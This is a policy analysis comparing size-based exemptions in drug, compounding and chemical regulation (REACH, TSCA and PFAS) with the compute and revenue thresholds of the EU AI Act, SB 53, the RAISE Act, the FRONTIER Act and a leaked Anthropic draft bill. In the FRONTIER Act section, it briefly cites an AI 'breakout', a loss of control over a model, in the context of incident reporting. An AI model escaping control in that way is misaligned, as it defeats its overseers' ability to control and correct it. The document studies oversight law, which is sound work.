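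Fees matter more for makers of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. A generic maker has to show that its product is equivalent to the original, but it does not repeat the original trials, so its other entry costs are far lower. These companies have also paid user fees since 2012, with no general waiver for small businesses. Those with at least 20 approved generics now pay an annual programme fee of about $1.9 million. Companies with six to 19 pay 40% of that, and those with five or fewer pay 10%. Generic makers also pay for each application and each factory.

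These tiers reduce the burden on small companies but do not remove it. The annual programme fee is about $190,000 per product for a company with one approved generic, $38,000 for a company with five and $9,500 for one with 200. The total fee also jumps at each boundary between tiers. A company with five generics pays about $570,000 more each year once it has a sixth, so it has no financial reason to launch a sixth that would earn less than that. It could also stay in the lower tier by withdrawing an old product, which would leave patients with one fewer supplier.

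It is difficult to tell how many companies the fees have driven out, because falling generic prices would also have made companies leave during much of the same period. The evidence on vaccines has the same problem. Danzon and Keuffel cite research showing that both regulatory requirements and competition contributed to manufacturers' exit.

### The 2012 compounding outbreak

Pharmacists have long mixed medicines for individual patients, for example to leave out an ingredient that causes an allergy. US law exempts this practice, called compounding, from drug approval, and the states do most of the licensing and inspection. That makes sense for a pharmacist who fills one prescription at a time, because a mistake harms few people and the revenue from one patient's medicine could not cover the cost of a trial.

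The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts had a pharmacy licence but made drugs in bulk and shipped them across the country. In 2012 it sold three contaminated batches of a steroid that doctors inject near the spine or into joints. It sent more than 17,000 vials to clinics in 23 states, and nearly 14,000 patients received injections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people with fungal meningitis or other infections, of whom 64 died. Federal prosecutors later put the death toll at more than 100.

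FDA inspectors had visited NECC years earlier, and the agency sent it a warning letter in 2006 but did not inspect it again before the outbreak. Courts disagreed about how much of the FDA's authority over compounding was still valid, and the agency left most of the supervision to Massachusetts. The state had also received complaints, which it settled without closing the company. NECC's exemption was based on its type of licence and took no account of how many people received its drugs, which determined the danger.

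Congress created a new tier in the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. A compounder can register with the FDA as an "outsourcing facility" and make sterile drugs in bulk without a prescription for each patient. In return, it must follow the manufacturing standards that apply to drug factories, accept FDA inspections and report serious side effects. It does not have to run clinical trials. The law set a base fee of $15,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and facilities with annual sales of $1 million or less pay a third of the normal amount.

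This tier is a good example of matching a duty to a danger. An inspection of NECC's clean rooms could have found the mould in its steroid vials, while trials of whether the steroid worked would not have. The tier's weakness is that registration is voluntary. A compounder that does not register may sell only against individual prescriptions, and somebody has to notice if it breaks that rule. NECC was already breaking a similar state rule in 2012, so a new tier might not have prevented the outbreak without inspectors to enforce the limit on unregistered compounders.

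### Approval as a source of trust

Approval may also help companies sell their drugs, which would offset some of its cost. Doctors cannot easily judge a new drug, and a company has a reason to exaggerate. Seidman points out that companies' concern for their reputation did not solve this problem. In Latin America, where rules were looser, manufacturers made broader claims for their drugs and disclosed less about the dangers than in the US. ITIF cites an argument by Katz (2007) that FDA approval makes drugs more valuable because buyers worry less about getting a bad one. Daniel Carpenter similarly argues in later work that the confidence approval creates can sustain a market.

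If this is right, unknown firms should gain the most. Suppose a working product is worth $100 to a buyer. The buyer thinks an established firm's product has a 90% chance of working and a newcomer's has a 50% chance, so will pay $90 for the first and $50 for the second. If a trusted test raises both chances to 95%, the established firm can charge $5 more and the newcomer $45 more. To recover the cost of a $1 million test, the established firm would need 200,000 sales and the newcomer about 22,000.

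The early data do not show such a gain in demand. Peltzman had raised the possibility that certification could increase demand enough to produce more new drugs, but the number fell. Outside hospitals, new drugs' average share of sales in their categories a year after launch fell from 14% before the law to less than 5% after it. However, the law also stopped companies from making exaggerated claims, and thalidomide had made doctors wary of new drugs. Either would have reduced sales even if approval increased trust. The benefit is probably greater today, as Danzon and Keuffel argue, because doctors now choose among far more drugs and many patients take several at once.

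AI buyers cannot yet rely on a comparable signal. Under California's SB 53, no agency tests a model before it goes on sale. A certificate for one version of a model may tell buyers little about the next. Outside tests could still help small developers sell to hospitals or banks, which want to know whether a model is accurate and keeps data private. A law that exempts small developers from such tests should therefore let them opt in, as compounders can, or it may deny them a certificate that would help them compete.

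Tests for catastrophic risk are different because they mostly protect people other than the buyer. A company that buys an AI model to answer customers' emails gains little from proof that the model will not help a stranger make a weapon, so the developer can't expect higher sales to cover the cost of that test.

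## Evidence from chemicals

The European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007, is the closest precedent for an AI law based on training compute. It requires more evidence as a firm's yearly tonnage of a substance rises, whereas US drug law requires much the same kind of evidence for every new drug.

### How REACH ties testing to tonnage

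A firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier of data on the substance's properties and dangers. The data requirements depend on annual tonnage, and each tier adds to the requirements of the tier below it. Firms had longer to register substances already on sale if they handled smaller amounts.

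| Tonnes a year, per firm | Examples of data the tier adds | Deadline for substances already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, mutations in bacteria | 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day toxicity study, report on safe use | 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day toxicity study, harm to unborn offspring | 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction, sometimes of cancer | 2010 |

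REACH's requirements also depend partly on how dangerous a substance is. Firms had to register known carcinogens by 2010 if they handled even one tonne a year. In the lowest tier, a substance that was already on sale needs toxicity data only if there are signs that it may be dangerous.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, pay lower registration fees. From 2013, the discount ranged from 35% for medium-sized firms to 95% for the smallest. But in a survey for the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), fees made up only 11% of what SMEs spent to register a typical substance in the 100-to-1,000-tonne tier.

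### What registration costs

For the Commission's study, consultants surveyed 1,076 firms by telephone and 566 online. They asked the online firms what each had paid to register a substance in 2013, including its share of any joint costs. The last column below is the median divided by the lowest tonnage in the tier.

| Tonnes a year | Average cost | Median cost | Median cost per tonne at the bottom of the tier |
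|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | €34,794 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 10 to 100 | €69,676 | €45,000 | €4,500 |
| 100 to 1,000 | €76,848 | €50,000 | €500 |
| 1,000 or more | €81,364 | €63,886 | €64 |

A firm at the bottom of the highest tier handles 1,000 times as much as a firm at the bottom of the lowest, but its median registration cost is only about three times as high, so the tiers offset very little of the disadvantage that a fixed cost creates for small quantities. Suppose an importer sells two tonnes a year of a speciality chemical at a margin of €5 per kilogram. It would need two years to recover a €20,000 registration cost, while a firm that sells 1,000 tonnes a year at the same margin would recover €64,000 in about five days. But the cost is a one-off, so a small firm that can raise the money may still find it worth paying.

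These figures come from few firms, especially in the lowest tier, where only 19 answered. Most firms in the two lower tiers did not have to register until 2018, so those that had already registered may be unusual. SMEs reported higher average costs than large firms in three of the four tiers, by 5% to 23%, and lower costs in the other. The study sensibly concludes only that SMEs may pay slightly more per substance.

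Fourteen of the 19 firms in the lowest tier were large companies. A large chemical company may sell hundreds of products in small amounts, so a tier based on the quantity of one product can give relief to large firms as well as small ones.

The 2013 registrations cost about €459 million in total, somewhat less than the €583 million that the Commission's impact assessment had predicted. However, the assessment was wrong about how firms would spend the money. It predicted that testing and other data would cost about €135,000 per substance in the 100-to-1,000-tonne tier, but the survey implied €34,000. Preparing dossiers and dealing with other registrants cost about €83,000, more than twice the €38,000 predicted.

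Firms may have spent less on tests partly because they left some out. Germany's environment agency screened 1,932 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes and found deficiencies in 58%. If dossiers in the tier below had similar gaps, €459 million understates what full compliance would have cost. Early cost estimates for AI laws could be too low for the same reason, because a developer that writes a thin safety framework will report a low cost.

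### Withdrawn substances and higher prices

Most firms absorbed the cost of registration. In the telephone survey, 123 firms gave their main response to it.

| Response | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Paid and changed nothing | 48% |
| Dropped products that were no longer profitable | 14% |
| Raised prices | 13% |
| Cut output to reach a cheaper tier or avoid registering | 9% |
| Did not register because of the substance's hazards | 8% |
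| Registered only for use in making other chemicals | 5% |
| None of these | 3% |

Only a small share raised prices, as one would expect from a one-off fixed cost. The study infers that prices rose for perhaps a fifth of the substances registered in 2013, but this estimate was not checked against market prices.

The 9% of firms that cut output are evidence of bunching, but they number only about 11. Based on the reported medians, firms appear to have the strongest reason to cut output at the 10-tonne threshold, where the cost more than doubles. Crossing 100 tonnes adds only about €5,000.

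Withdrawals are harder to judge because the law is meant to cause some of them. The public is probably safer when a firm drops a carcinogen instead of registering it, but not when it drops a harmless dye because of low sales. In the survey, firms cited low profits more often than hazards as the reason. Chemical companies also retire old products every year without any new rule, and the study could not measure how many of the withdrawals would have happened anyway.

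ECHA's records provide a count that does not depend on firms' opinions. Companies planned to register 3,103 substances by the 2013 deadline. They did not register 933 of these but registered 828 others that nobody had announced, so the total was only 3% below the plan. A collapse in supply is therefore unlikely, but the records do not show whether firms stopped selling the 933 substances, reduced their output or found that someone else was registering them.

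Before the 2018 deadline, trade associations expected much larger losses. PCI Magazine's *Survey Shows REACH to Have Significant Impact on SMEs* reports that 60% of 65 small coatings makers expected to lose up to ten raw materials each, and that the British Coatings Federation predicted the loss of many thousands of niche materials. According to ECHA, 5,314 companies registered 10,708 substances for that deadline, 7,462 of them new to the register. Thousands of low-volume substances therefore survived, but testing the prediction would require a comparable count of the substances previously on sale.

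### Small firms and concentration

The Commission's study concludes that REACH affected SMEs more severely than large firms. SMEs had fewer specialists and smaller financial reserves, and often had to rely on outside advisers. When the Commission asked the public to name the most burdensome EU laws for SMEs, REACH came first, with over 50% more responses than the law in second place. But people choose whether to answer such a consultation, so the responses are a better measure of how much a law annoys people than of how much it costs.

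The evidence that REACH made the industry more concentrated is weak. Firms told the consultants that higher costs might force small competitors out or discourage new ones, but the study did not measure any change in market shares. Its survey also reached few of the smallest firms and could not include those that had already closed. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), a later evaluation, also drew on studies by outside consultants. The evidence from chemicals is weaker than Thomas's comparison of small and large drug companies.

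The effect on research is also uncertain. Nearly half of the firms surveyed moved some research staff or money to compliance. But 26% of firms in the telephone survey said their research had increased, and 10% in the online survey said their research budgets had increased. Some of this research went into finding substitutes for dangerous substances, which many firms saw as a cost of the law rather than as innovation.

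### How firms share data and costs

Firms that make or import the same substance normally have to register it together. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the shared data, and the others buy a "letter of access" to use it. This avoids repeating animal tests and lets the firms split a cost that each would otherwise bear alone.

REACH requires cost sharing to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, but firms disagree about what is fair, and this has caused many disputes. The Commission's study examined a hypothetical group of five firms with €200,000 in joint costs, including €110,000 for administration, such as contacting members and negotiating contracts. The table compares dividing the administrative costs equally with dividing them in proportion to the lowest tonnage in each firm's tier.

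| Tonnes a year | Equal share | Cost per kg | Share by tier | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | €22,000 | €0.01 | €52,108 | €0.03 |
| 1,000 | €22,000 | €0.02 | €52,108 | €0.05 |
| 200 | €22,000 | €0.11 | €5,211 | €0.03 |
| 20 | €22,000 | €1.10 | €521 | €0.03 |
| 2 | €22,000 | €11.00 | €52 | €0.03 |

With equal shares, the smallest member pays 1,000 times as much per kilogram as the largest. The study describes this as discriminatory and favours dividing the costs by tier. Large members could reply that signing a contract with a small firm takes as much work as signing one with a large firm, and that €52 would not cover it. That is a reasonable argument for a modest basic fee, but it does not justify charging a two-tonne importer a fifth of the cost of meetings about studies that only the largest members need.

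Many agreements also favoured large companies by letting a corporate group buy one letter of access for all its subsidiaries. Suppose ten registrants share €110,000 equally, and six of them belong to one group. If each registrant pays, the group owes €66,000 and the four independent firms owe €11,000 each. If the group counts as one member, it and the four independent firms owe €22,000 each.

Many groups also charged latecomers extra, often about 10% of the original price for each year after the first registration. A €20,000 letter from 2010 would cost €36,000 in 2018. Early registrants justified the surcharge by arguing that they had tied up their money, but EU inflation had not exceeded 3.1% in any year since 2010. ECHA's Board of Appeal had already declared the practice discriminatory, yet many agreements kept it. The surcharge undermined the later deadlines for low-volume substances,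 since firms that used the extra time had to pay their competitors more.

In 2016 the Commission adopted a regulation that requires data-sharing agreements to itemise their costs and lets a firm pay only for the data its own registration needs. But if members cannot agree on how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share by default. Any plan for AI developers to share safety tests would also have to decide who sets the price, and the established firms that run the first tests would be in the best position to set it.

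### Danger in small quantities

The formula for an efficient exemption assumes that harm grows with output. That is often true of a single substance, but tonnage is a poor way to compare the harm from substances that differ in toxicity.

Persistence makes the problem worse. Suppose a factory releases one tonne a year of a chemical that breaks down by only 1% a year. The amount in the environment rises until yearly breakdown equals yearly release, which happens at 100 tonnes. If the chemical broke down by 99% a year, the factory would have to release about 100 tonnes a year to keep the same amount in the environment. A yearly limit on tonnage therefore treats the persistent chemical as 100 times less important, even though equal amounts of the two remain in the environment.

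Under REACH, firms do not have to carry out a chemical safety assessment for a substance below 10 tonnes a year, even if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction. The European Commission (2020) reviewed whether to extend the duty to such substances. In ECHA's *Registration Statistics*, 1,968 of the 7,244 substances with full registrations had a combined tonnage below 10, so probably none of their producers had to carry out the assessment.

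REACH partly makes up for this with a separate list of especially dangerous substances that nobody may use without authorisation, whatever the quantity. The list had 31 entries in 2015, and ECHA estimated that an application cost about €230,000. However, officials must know that a substance is dangerous before they can list it, and tonnage determines how much data they receive. They may never learn enough to list a substance that every firm handles in amounts below one tonne.

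### The US exemption for low volumes and PFAS

The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical, and the agency then has 90 days to review it. A company of any size that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review.

Many applicants used the exemption for PFAS, a large family of fluorine-based chemicals that repel water and grease and barely break down in nature. The EPA granted low-volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, according to congressional testimony summarised by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In *Greasing the skids*, a critique for the Environmental Defense Fund, Denison called the exemption "obscure and opaque" and complained that new PFAS were reaching the market through it with little difficulty.

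In April 2021 the EPA announced that new PFAS were unlikely to qualify for the exemption any longer. BIC Magazine's *EPA Reforms New Chemicals Review Process* reports that the agency cited their complex chemistry, possible health effects and persistence, and said they were hard to review in 30 days. A final rule from the EPA (2024) made the exclusion permanent from January 2025 and also excluded certain other chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things. Companies using the exemption must now wait for the agency's approval before they start production, even if the agency misses its deadline.

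The new rule kept the volume limit for ordinary chemicals but excluded PFAS, for which volume was clearly misleading. It also made PFAS ineligible for a related exemption for chemicals with low releases and exposure, even though that exemption considers how much of a chemical reaches people. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA* (2024) records a complaint that the EPA had not adequately assessed the effect on small businesses. The complaint may be fair, but an estimate of compliance costs alone would not settle whether small businesses should keep the exemption, because PFAS last just as long when a small company makes them.

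### Chemical rules in 2026

The EU has set aside a broad revision of REACH for now. The Commission announced the revision in 2020 to improve dossiers, identify dangerous substances better and control imports. Its internal quality board rejected a draft in September 2025, and in April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). Roswall said it was the wrong time because the industry faced high energy costs and Asian competition, according to The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*.

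The Commission can still change technical annexes with the approval of a committee of national officials. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, expects that registration of polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, will not go ahead. A smaller change, still possible, would account for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. REACH mostly leaves this out because substances are assessed one by one. Britain, which runs its own version of REACH, has postponed its registration deadlines to between 2029 and 2031, according to C&I's *EU REACH regulation*.

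Imports may now leave a bigger gap than the tiers do. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes 2,603 inspections across 29 countries, in which one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. A European producer that pays to register a substance therefore competes with importers that do not. This leakage does not come from an exemption, so moving a threshold would not stop it.

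In the US, the argument is mostly about delay. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June and was missing its 90-day and 30-day deadlines. An industry witness, Carey, told a House hearing in January that the agency had received only 154 new-chemical submissions in 2025, down 70%, because innovation had moved abroad. Slow reviews may well have contributed, but a count of submissions is not enough to separate their effect from that of other reasons to invest elsewhere.

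A House draft bill discussed at that hearing would let the EPA exempt a chemical from review if another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had already approved it, according to Hill Heat (2026). The exemption would cover production in the US but not imports. A Senate draft released in February would change how the EPA reviews new chemicals and extend its power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

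Testimony published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) makes a good case for some lighter rules. Chip factories use tiny amounts of specialised chemicals in sealed clean rooms, and testing one can take up to 15 years, by which time the industry has moved on to another chemical. Low volume comes with low exposure in this case, so the risk to the public may be small. But that depends on the clean room and on what happens to the waste, and a limit in kilograms measures neither.

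### Tonnage and training compute

Tonnage and training compute are easy to calculate in advance but only loosely related to hazard. A chemical firm can add up the tonnes it sells from its invoices, and an AI developer can estimate the number of arithmetic operations used in training from how many chips it uses and how long they run.

Tonnage and training compute leave out different things. Toxicologists distinguish hazard, the harm a substance can do, from exposure, how much of it reaches people. Tonnage roughly measures exposure but barely reflects hazard. Training compute roughly measures what a model can do, and so its hazard, but does not measure how many people use it. The nearest equivalent of tonnage in AI would be the number of users or the computing used to answer them. A REACH-style tier based on users would miss a dangerous model with few customers, just as REACH can miss a potent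 carcinogen sold in small quantities.

A fixed compute threshold also needs regular revision, because the models below it keep improving. REACH's tonnage tiers don't become outdated in this way, since a tonne of benzene is as toxic now as it was in 2007. Even so, the EU has tried for six years to revise REACH and failed, which suggests that lawmakers should not count on passing a new statute each time a compute threshold needs updating.

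REACH also uses its threshold more narrowly than California's SB 53 does. Tonnage determines how much a firm must find out about a substance, but authorities can restrict a substance at any tonnage if the results show serious danger. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide which developers have duties under it at all, and it provides no similar way to restrict a dangerous model below the compute threshold. A law that used compute the way REACH uses tonnage would require some tests at a low threshold and base the heavier duties on the results.

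The EPA's exclusion of PFAS is harder to copy for AI. Chemists can recognise PFAS from their structure before any testing, so a company knows in advance that it can't use the exemption. AI developers have no equally clear way to recognise a dangerous model before training it. The training data might sometimes indicate the danger, as when a developer trains a small model on the genetics of dangerous viruses, but a general-purpose model can acquire a dangerous skill from ordinary text and code.

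## How AI laws divide developers, and who argued for which line

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties mainly according to the model. Recent US laws base them first on the model and then on its developer's finances. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same two thresholds as California's SB 53. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House in July, would add a third tier and count spending as well as revenue.

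| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of any general-purpose model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Basic duties | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Model report; incident reports within 15 days | Model report; incident reports within 72 hours | Model report; incident reports within 72 hours |
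| Where higher tiers start | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Revenue above $500 million last year | Same as California | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Extra duties | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks | Same as California, plus registration and fees | Large: framework, risk summaries, yearly audit, registration and fees. Very large: also a licensed verifier |
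| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, higher tier only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, higher tier only | $1 million per violation per day, all tiers |
| Who can change the thresholds | The Commission | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | A state office recommends updates yearly from 2028 | The Commerce Department, upwards only |
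| Status | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Before the House |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related". The federal bill would override all three where they regulate transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

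That will not happen soon. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

In California and New York, a lower-tier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer of any size that trained a frontier model and hid an incident.

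### The EU's presumption and its relief for smaller firms

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU market. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk.

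The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Bommasani and colleagues list the other criteria, including the size of the training dataset, results on capability tests, and a reach of at least 10,000 business users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the numerical threshold misses. None of the three US texts in the table gives officials a comparable way to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

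The AI Act gives small and medium-sized firms simpler paperwork, priority access to supervised test programmes and lower maximum fines. The 2026 amendments extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. But the relief mostly concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A start-up with 30 employees still has to test its model and reduce the risks if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

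The law's relief for small firms is weakest for the most capable models, as the rules on fines show. If a small firm with a turnover of €20 million breaks the rules for high-risk systems, the maximum fine is usually the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million, which is €600,000. If it breaks the rules for general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the two, €15 million, which is three-quarters of its turnover. The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine that large, because it has to keep fines proportionate.

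### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill still places two main duties on every developer of a model above 10^26 operations.

One duty of a developer in the lowest tier is to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk the developer made under its safety framework. Since developers in this tier do not have to write a framework, their reports may contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

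The other is to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so OpenAI's July breakout, which the company did not have to disclose under SB 53, would probably have counted.

The higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. The table applies the tests to four hypothetical developers, each of which has steady annual revenue and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

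| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties under SB 53 | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with few customers | $30 million | $3 billion | Basic | Lowest |
| Growing start-up | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Basic | Large |
| Retailer that trained one model | $150 billion | $400 million | Full | Lowest |
| Leading AI company | $60 billion | $90 billion | Full | Very large |

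The spending test addresses one of Bommasani and colleagues' objections to company-size thresholds, because it exempts the retailer, whose business is mostly outside AI. It also covers the start-up, which earns $400 million a year and would not face California's full duties.

The research lab's place in the lowest tier is harder to justify. The lab spends $1 billion a year on AI but stays in that tier because it has hardly begun to sell anything. It can clearly afford a $1 million safety framework, which would add 0.03% to its three-year spending. This gap in the rules is narrow, because a lab leaves the lowest tier once it earns about $17 million a year, but a lab could train several very capable models before then.

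The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending. A developer whose AI spending is just below $1 billion could therefore stay out of the large tier by cutting its safety tests. Few developers will be that close to the threshold, but excluding security and evaluation from the definition would remove the incentive with no drawback.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test once a year for skills useful in making biological weapons. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test, while the verifier also judges whether once a year is often enough.

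The verifier must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the proposed fixes are adequate. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, prefers this arrangement to writing technical standards into the law, because verifiers can update their methods as models change.

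### Thresholds that can only rise

The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. It could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

Officials cannot lower the compute threshold, which conflicts with the bill's other instructions. They must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and they must account for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 could do what took 10^26 in 2026. That would be a reason to lower the threshold.

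The restriction does protect small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, and it assures investors that a start-up below the threshold will stay there unless it grows or Congress acts. The restriction would do less harm if the bill gave officials another way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold, as the EU's designation power does.

The bill's emergency powers cover smaller developers that its heavier duties do not. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations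 would cost up to $10 million a day.

The Secretary may not know when to use this power against a small developer. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers need a verifier. For other developers, officials would depend on incident reports, audits of large developers, whistleblowers and their own tests. An order also could not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

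### How the thresholds moved

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, regardless of the developer's revenue. A start-up that spent its investors' money on one such training run would have had the same duties as Google.

SB 53 initially gave start-ups even less relief. In *SB 53* (2025), its July analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that covered every developer above 10^26 operations. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. In a second analysis, the committee lists this increase among many changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

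| Version | Threshold for full duties | Duties of frontier developers below it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | None |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, after committee changes in July | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | None |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Model reports and incident reports |

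The September changes removed most duties for developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. But they required developers with a frontier model and less than $100 million in revenue, which would have had no duties under the July version, to publish model reports and report incidents.

The same changes also reduced the burden on the largest developers. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered, though the Attorney General could not have added less well-resourced developers without a new statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's yearly recommendations similarly aim to keep the definitions focused on frontier developers.

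New York also softened its law. The Assembly committee noted in September 2025 that the version awaiting the governor's decision had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. The amended act lowers these maximums to $1 million and $3 million but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

In Congress, the duty to hire a licensed verifier shifted to a smaller group of developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that placed it on all large frontier developers. A month later, the FRONTIER Act applied it only to the new very large tier and required an ordinary audit for the other large developers.

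### What investors and trade groups wanted

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, led the case against SB 1047 on behalf of start-ups. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a general partner, said that the bill blindsided founders and investors. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the firm wants laws to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Perault says he is concerned that large firms will capture regulation and entrench themselves.

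If a law must regulate development, this concern favors a revenue threshold. Suppose a start-up raises $200 million and spends $110 million of it on one training run above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have imposed every duty on it before it had any customers. SB 53 imposes only the basic duties until its annual revenue passes $500 million, when it can pay for a framework from that revenue.

The argument is sound on ability to pay, but weaker for a start-up with rich investors, which can afford compliance long before it has revenue. It also leaves out how dangerous the model is. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the kind of company that a revenue threshold exempts.

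Three business groups took nearly the opposite position on SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wrote to the legislature that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size" and, citing DeepSeek, objected that it excluded small developers of risky models.

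This letter is the clearest case of groups that represent large developers asking for duties on small ones. Bommasani and colleagues had raised the same concern, so the groups may have been sincere. Their request also fits Singla's evidence that large firms prefer rules that cover small firms too.

But the groups wanted less frequent risk reports, more protection for trade secrets, lighter penalties and at least 60 days to correct a violation, and did not ask for the expensive duties that would have done most to hold back small rivals. They may have hoped mainly to weaken the bill, or to make it harder to pass by adding small companies to its opponents.

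### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess frontier developers. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

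David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objected that the draft covered too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft counts models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

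SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, which implies that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $10 million in 2024. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $2.5 million in 2028. A fixed threshold at 10^25 would then cover companies far smaller than today's leading developers.

However, a compute threshold alone doesn't determine how much a start-up has to do, because a law can start at 10^25 operations and still reserve its expensive duties for developers with high revenue. Start-ups that sell general-purpose models in Europe already face the 10^25 threshold. Sacks is right that a low, fixed threshold needs either regular updates or a second test, but lawmakers can add one of those without leaving everything below 10^26 unregulated.

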